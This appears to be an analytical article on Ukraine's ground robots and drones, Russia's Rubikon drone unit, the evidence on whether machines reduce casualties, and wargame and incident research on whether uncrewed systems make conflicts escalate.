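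A commander in the unit confirmed the story, but there is no independent confirmation. The dates in one account also don't fit the mission's claimed length. Kyiv Post cites a report of 15 November that placed the mission in late October and early November, which is about three weeks, though it may have started earlier. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* says the robot shielded Ukrainian infantry from repeated attacks. If so, it was an outpost in front of soldiers and did not replace them.

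Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, doubts that ground robots can hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. A tank crew has trouble seeing a man who crawls up close, and a robot's operator sees even less. Russian infiltrators, who move in groups of one to three, can get past a single camera. Soldiers can also search cellars, dig, repair their own weapons and talk to the prisoners they take. Tollast still thinks robots regularly save lives in evacuation, supply and mine clearing.

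Ifri judged in February 2026 that Ukraine's ground robots "remain experimental", mainly because the enemy can see them and they lose contact with their operators. That judgement now looks out of date for supply, because the monthly number of missions has quadrupled since January, but it still seems right for combat.

Zinkevych told CNN that the aim was to replace a third of infantry with drones and robots in 2026. His corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said that units which use robots actively could need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry at the front by the end of the year, and up to 80 per cent fewer in future. No public figures show whether any unit has achieved these reductions.

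The meaning of "replace" is also unclear in an army with so few soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should have, and that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres. A brigade at 55 per cent strength is already missing 45 per cent of its people, more than a one-third cut would remove. Its robots may be filling places that were already empty, without allowing any soldiers to leave the front.

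### How danger moves to crews and drivers

RAND points out that remote control doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, but that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. According to CSIS, one FPV strike can require three to six people. The soldier who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda said one combat robot needed at least four, including the crew of a drone that relays the signal.

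A rough way to compare the danger is to multiply the number of people by the hours they spend within the enemy's reach. The table does this for a 250-kilogram load and a 20-kilometre route. It assumes that soldiers each carry 20 kilograms and walk there and back at 4 kilometres an hour, and that a robot has a crew of four and takes five hours per attempt.

| Method | People | Hours for each person | Person-hours |
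|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Robot, every attempt arrives | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Robot, one attempt in five arrives | 4 | 25 | 100 |

If every robot arrives, using robots is the safer method unless an hour in the crew's dugout is more than 6.5 times as dangerous as an hour on the road. If only one in five arrives, that threshold falls to 1.3 times. The dugout is normally much safer than the road, so robots are usually the safer method, but the enemy can change that by targeting the crews.

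Drivers also stay in danger, because they have to bring the robots, their cargo and their batteries to starting points, many of which Russia's Molniya drones can reach. Losses on supply and evacuation runs have been so heavy that units are short of pickup trucks, according to Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains that defenders prefer to hit supplies on the way because this is often easier than hitting troops already in contact.

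Repair crews also have to work fairly near the front, or each broken robot would be out of use for weeks. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that they have to modify practically every model before they can use it. If a valuable robot gets stuck in a crater, engineers may be tempted to go out and free it, which would expose them on the road the robot was meant to keep people off.

### Rubikon and the hunt for operators

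Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up Rubikon in August 2024 as a centre that develops drones, trains crews and fights. Its detachments mainly attack Ukrainian drone teams and supply lines, often further behind the front than ordinary units do. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), Rubikon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Its members earn far more than ordinary soldiers and get equipment straight from manufacturers.

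A drone crew is hard to hide completely because it needs antennas, deliveries of drones and a connection to other units. Rubikon's drones hit antennas and Starlink terminals as well as people, and it shoots down the heavy night bombers that Ukrainian crews also use to carry supplies. A crew that survives but loses its antenna can't fly until somebody drives in a replacement, which exposes the driver.

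The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that Rubikon published videos of 31 strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November, though the outlet could not verify each one. The actual number of strikes probably grew less than 72-fold, because a unit that wants to look fearsome will also publish more of its videos. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka, which had no reason to flatter Rubikon, provide better evidence. They blamed it for some Russian advances, saying it had stopped them from supplying their infantry and drone positions. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, this has not been enough for a Russian breakthrough.

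One Ukrainian brigade "reportedly lost 70% of its drone operators in a single week" to Rubikon, according to Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026). The article doesn't identify the brigade, date or source, and "lost" could include people with light wounds. The percentage also means little without the number of operators. If the brigade had only 20, it lost 14, and a single missile could cause that many casualties. The claim is possible, but it shouldn't be used to measure how dangerous the job is.

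Operators are valuable targets because they take longer to replace than drones. Terminal guidance makes beginners more useful, but they still have to learn to hide an antenna and plan a safe route. Rubikon has a similar difficulty, and has lowered its recruiting standards to grow. It also takes drone teams from ordinary regiments, which then have fewer drones to protect their own infantry.

Ukraine targets Russian drone crews in return. Robert Brovdi made them the main target of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces after he took command in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests*. Ukrainian crews found some Russian positions by following fibre-optic cables left over from earlier attacks. One Russian blogger wrote that Ukraine was even firing HIMARS, an American rocket system, at drone crews. In 2026 Ukrainian special forces also struck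 at least three Rubikon sites well behind the front, including a supply base near Mariupol in April.

The same blogger noticed that the pressure on Russian supply lines had eased because the Ukrainians had "thrown" all their efforts into finding drone crews. If this is accurate, hunting operators makes the roads safer for Russian drivers, at least for a while. Ukraine may still benefit, since each crew it kills would have attacked many vehicles. Tollast told the Financial Times that Ukraine needed a clear, centralised plan against Rubikon (RUSI, *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors*, 2025). As part of such a plan, Ukraine would have to choose between targeting crews and targeting trucks.

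Russian crews disagree about how to survive. One blogger told them to change positions more often, while another warned that Ukrainian scouts would see them move and advised "Less movement—longer life". The second blogger also wanted operators and engineers to sit apart, so that one strike could not kill both.

### Decoys that protect people

The second blogger also recommended setting up many false antennas. If a crew adds four identical-looking decoys to its real antenna, a strike on one of the five at random has only a 20 per cent chance of hitting the crew. The protection disappears if only one antenna transmits or if soldiers visit only one. A good decoy therefore has to send signals, give off heat or move, and machines can do all this without anyone nearby.

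Trevithick (October 2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception was becoming a main task for uncrewed machines in the Army's new plans. Ukraine has already used a drone boat to lure Russian jets near Novorossiysk.

A supply robot can draw fire even if nobody planned to use it as a decoy. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports that about 15 Russian FPV drones attacked one Ukrainian robot during an evacuation. At $500 each, the drones cost about $7,500, roughly half the price of a TerMIT robot, so Russia may have come out ahead financially. But those drones could no longer be used against soldiers elsewhere. A robot that attracts drones does not protect the casualty it is carrying.

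### Whether machines have reduced losses

Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times". The second claim would be true only if someone would have died on every one of those missions had soldiers gone instead.

At the illustrative 2 per cent risk per trip used earlier for a driver, 22,000 trips with two people in each vehicle would have led to about 880 people being hit, not all of them fatally. If each robot replaced 13 soldiers on foot at the same risk, the figure would be about 5,700. Some missions replaced nobody, because without a robot the commander would have waited for fog or sent a heavy drone. The number of missions alone isn't enough to work out how many were of each kind.

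The claim that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent comes from a forecast. Bidochko traces the figure to a 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff, which estimated how much systematic use of robots could reduce casualties in the units they support. Most units had no robots at the time, and "up to" means the figure is the model's most optimistic result. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that the General Staff has credited robots with achieving this reduction, and Euromaidan Press repeats the claim.

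A better test would compare units that received robots with similar units still waiting for them. Suppose weekly casualties per 1,000 soldiers fell from 10 to 7 in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second. Since casualties fell by 1 even without robots, perhaps because of the weather, the robots account for 2 of the 3 fewer casualties in the first group.

The count would have to include operators, repair crews and drivers, wherever they died. The units compared would also need to have held similar lengths of front against similar attacks, since a brigade that gives up a dangerous position will lose fewer people too. The slow deliveries of 2026 make such a comparison possible, because some units got their robots months before others that had ordered them. The comparison would be most reliable if the order of delivery depended on factory delays. If the army sent robots first to its best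 brigades, or to those in most trouble, the two groups would differ from the start.

Robots have very probably saved lives in supply and evacuation, because many soldiers died doing these jobs and robots now do most of them in units such as the 3rd Assault Brigade. There is no good evidence yet that robots have lowered the Ukrainian army's total losses. Too few of the wounded are evacuated by robot to change the total much, and Russian drones have become more dangerous over the same period, so losses could have risen even while robots prevented many deaths. Ukraine's General Staff could compare the robot missions recorded in Delta with its casualties, but it has not published the casualty figures by unit that others would need to do the same.

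## Whether using machines makes fighting more or less likely to spread

A supply robot can spare soldiers a dangerous walk along one road, but the total number of troops in danger also depends on how often fighting starts and how far it spreads. Machines could make clashes more common, because leaders may take more risks when no crew is in danger. They could also keep clashes small, because a government has less reason to retaliate for a wrecked drone than for a dead pilot.

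### Risk-taking and retaliation

Leaders can lose public support when soldiers die, so the fear of casualties discourages them from going to war. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that if machines remove that fear, wars become easier to start and should start more often. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect more low-intensity clashes between rivals of similar strength, any of which could grow into a wider war.

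A 2016 survey gives this argument some support. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald asked experts and the public about sending an aircraft into a contested area (*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, 2017). Half read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft. Almost 70 per cent were willing to send drones, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, though agreeing to a deployment in a questionnaire is much easier than ordering one.

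Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, has made the fullest case that losing an uncrewed machine leads to less retaliation than losing a crewed one. He argues that the loss causes less anger, that leaders feel less need to destroy the weapon responsible, and that they can keep quiet about what happened. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, and a summit between the two countries collapsed. Lin-Greenberg says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone.

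Both arguments can be right. In his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones tempt leaders into more operations, and he predicts "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*). Whether crews end up safer then depends on how many more clashes there are and how much milder they become, because small risks add up over many incidents.

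Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 4 per cent chance of spreading. If the incidents are independent, the chance of a wider fight is about 34 per cent a year. If drones cut the risk per incident to 1 per cent but triple the number of incidents, the yearly chance falls to 26 per cent. If they instead increase the number fivefold, it rises to 39 per cent. These figures are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones.

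### Seven teams and a missing aircraft

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the retaliation argument on 28 people with military experience. Working in seven teams, they played planners at an American air operations centre, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

Every team read nearly the same story. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams, chosen at random, read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 propeller plane and that all four people aboard had died.

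None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions or a show of force, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3 per cent) that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew.

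A harder problem is that the two stories differed in more than whether the plane had a crew. The MC-12 costs about $17 million and the Predator a little over $4 million, and players may have assumed that commanders send old drones on less important missions. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) discusses this problem in survey experiments, where changing one detail can lead people to infer others. The teams that lost a crew never mentioned the cost of the plane, though, so price probably explains little of the difference.

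Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers to test whether pilots' deaths alone explain why losing a crewed aircraft provokes a stronger response than losing a drone. Some officers read that the pilot had been rescued or captured. On average, they still chose stronger responses than officers who read about a drone.

The restraint had limits. One team that lost a drone threatened to use force if it happened again and planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights, which would put aircrew within reach of the same missiles. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from countries with few drones. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought nobody would retaliate. No other researchers seem to have published a direct replication.

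### When software also makes the decisions

People made every decision in Lin-Greenberg's games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) is the best-known attempt to find out what changes when machines make some of them. It drew on a wargame set in a future where all sides had autonomous weapons and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance a regionally dominant China.

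In a RAND wargame, the fighting grew until it killed people. "It was a different game after that," said Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, so the game can't separate the effect of whether people or machines made the decisions from the effect of which were present. RAND still concluded that different mixes of people and machines could change how a crisis escalates. The likely effects of each of the four basic combinations follow partly from RAND's findings and partly from the accidents with Patriot and other air defences.

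| Who decides | Who is in the field | Speed | Signalling | Danger to crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Crews | Usually slow enough for leaders to consult | Clear, because a leader has put lives at stake | High from the first shot, and a death adds pressure to retaliate |
| People | Machines | About the same | Weaker, because the sender risks only equipment | Low at first, but leaders may start more clashes |
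| Software | Crews | Seconds | Confusing, because a rival can't tell an order from an error | Probably the highest, because a mistake can kill before anyone steps in |
| Software | Machines | Seconds | Poorest, because software may miss an offer to stop | Low until the fighting reaches people nearby |

RAND found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Players in another of Lin-Greenberg's exercises sometimes chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked to send both. A government that wants to protect its aircrew may therefore still send them, because the risk to them could help deter an enemy.

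RAND's players also raised the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve. This is a poor signal in practice because a rival can see a bomber on radar but can't see a software setting, and has no reason to believe an announcement about one.

Burgess Laird warns in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, enemy software programmed to exploit every opening may treat this as an opening and attack harder. He also fears that a country facing very fast weapons would want to strike first, before it lost the means to. In his example, NATO drones attack Russian air defences in Kaliningrad around 2030 to help drive back an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same defences, so Moscow might think its nuclear weapons were the real target.

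Laird offers arguments but no data. Crewed bombers attacking Kaliningrad would also cause much the same fear. His point about speed is more specific to machines. If leaders need 30 minutes to meet and software responds to each attack within 10 seconds, there is time for 180 moves before they discuss the first. But weapons still have to travel, and a propeller-driven Shahed takes more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. Fast decisions are therefore most dangerous when the two forces are already close together, as when warships shadow each other in a strait. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may act would also help there.

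### Wargames since 2023

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from early 2023, in which experienced national security professionals had different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. Knowing less made them escalate more, but only once fighting had begun. This suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI is more likely to make a war worse than to start one.

Other games use AI as the leaders' advisers. In a Taiwan crisis game played in December 2024, an AI version of the US National Security Council acted defensively while the human version kept escalating, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, came to nearly the opposite view after her own tests. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told an interviewer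 quoted by Futurism. The results probably depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Models from 2024 are also long out of date, and a language model advising a president does a very different job from the software in a drone.

The most relevant recent wargame is *Aquatic Tiger*, played in November 2025 (Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues, 2026). Former American officials and other experts played out a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States had many long-range uncrewed submarines. The China team destroyed these submarines without hesitation. It escalated rapidly, to a full blockade and strikes on Taiwanese bases, after a Chinese frigate was sunk, apparently by a torpedo or an uncrewed submarine. The team assumed the United States was involved.

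The loss of a crewed ship seems to have mattered far more than the loss of machines, as Lin-Greenberg would expect. But the weapon that sank the ship may have been uncrewed. A state has less cause to retaliate when it loses a machine rather than a crew, but no less cause when a machine kills its people.

The game also supported the risk-taking argument. The American team wouldn't risk its few attack submarines at the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, so it sent uncrewed ones. It might have stayed out if it hadn't had the uncrewed submarines. The game illustrates both arguments, but it can't show how strong either is because it was a single game with no crewed version for comparison.

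Rules could prevent some accidental clashes. Existing agreements at sea require precautions such as a constant lookout, which a vessel with nobody aboard can't keep in the usual sense. After a war game set in the South China Sea, Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, proposed that the United States and its allies adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The rules would make American craft behave predictably, but they couldn't stop a Chinese captain from ramming one.

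### Iran's shootdown of a Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a broader war because the drone had no crew.

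However, Trump said he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites only ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States had been prepared to kill people in response to that loss, which none of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams recommended.

The case also shows why drones attract fire. An Iranian commander said his forces could have shot down a nearby American plane carrying about 35 people but chose the drone. If that is true, the drone gave Iran a way to attack the United States without killing anyone. Without it, Iran might have fired at the crewed plane or not fired at all.

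### Other incidents, from 2015 to 2026

Two incidents in 2015 come close to a controlled comparison of how a state responds to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and one of its two crew members died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, but did not attack Turkey itself, a NATO member.

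The drone attack on Tower 22 in January 2024 shows how quickly deaths can end a country's restraint. Iranian-backed militias had attacked American troops in the region more than 150 times since the previous October, and the United States had answered with a few limited strikes. Five days after the drone killed three soldiers, the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The militias may have thought of each drone as a small provocation, but whether it remained one depended on an air-defence crew stopping it.

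In 2025, Russian drones often entered NATO airspace, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. None of these incidents led to a wider fight. Russia seems to have been willing to send drones more often than jets, and NATO was more willing to fire at the drones. This fits the prediction of more incidents with milder results.

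States can respond less mildly to attempts to seize uncrewed craft when they are already at war. In 2022, Iran twice seized small uncrewed American surveillance craft and gave them up without a shot being fired. In 2026, when the United States and Iran were at war, American forces destroyed two boats that tried to seize an uncrewed Saildrone.

Schleusener cites Azerbaijan's use of drones in 2020 as an example of how drones give leaders more options. That war, over Nagorno-Karabakh, killed more than 6,000 soldiers in about six weeks, so the idea that drones make conflicts milder can't apply to every war in which they are used. The idea fits isolated clashes between states that both want to avoid war much better than it fits wars in which a government has decided to take territory.

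### How far players stand in for leaders

Nobody played Katunia in Lin-Greenberg's games, so the games measured how a country first responds to a loss, but not whether fighting then spread. The players were also American and mostly military. A president has to think about voters and allies, and Chinese or Russian officers might react differently to losing a drone.

Wargame players know that nobody will really die, which may make them bolder. War on the Rocks points out that they also tend to act when real leaders would wait, because doing nothing is dull. This bias should affect drone teams and crewed teams alike, so the difference between the two teams' recommendations is more reliable than the number of strikes they recommended.

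Real leaders have sometimes held back after losing a crew. During the 1962 missile crisis, a Soviet missile killed the pilot of an American U-2 over Cuba. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. Presidents Kennedy and Nixon both considered strikes but ordered none, although Nixon sent a large naval force towards Korea. Kennedy's military chiefs had pressed for an attack, much as the planners in Lin-Greenberg's games did. The games are therefore probably a better guide to what officers recommend after losing a crew than to what a president will do. The real gap between responses to losing a drone and losing a crew is likely to be smaller than the gap in the games, which was none in four against three in three.
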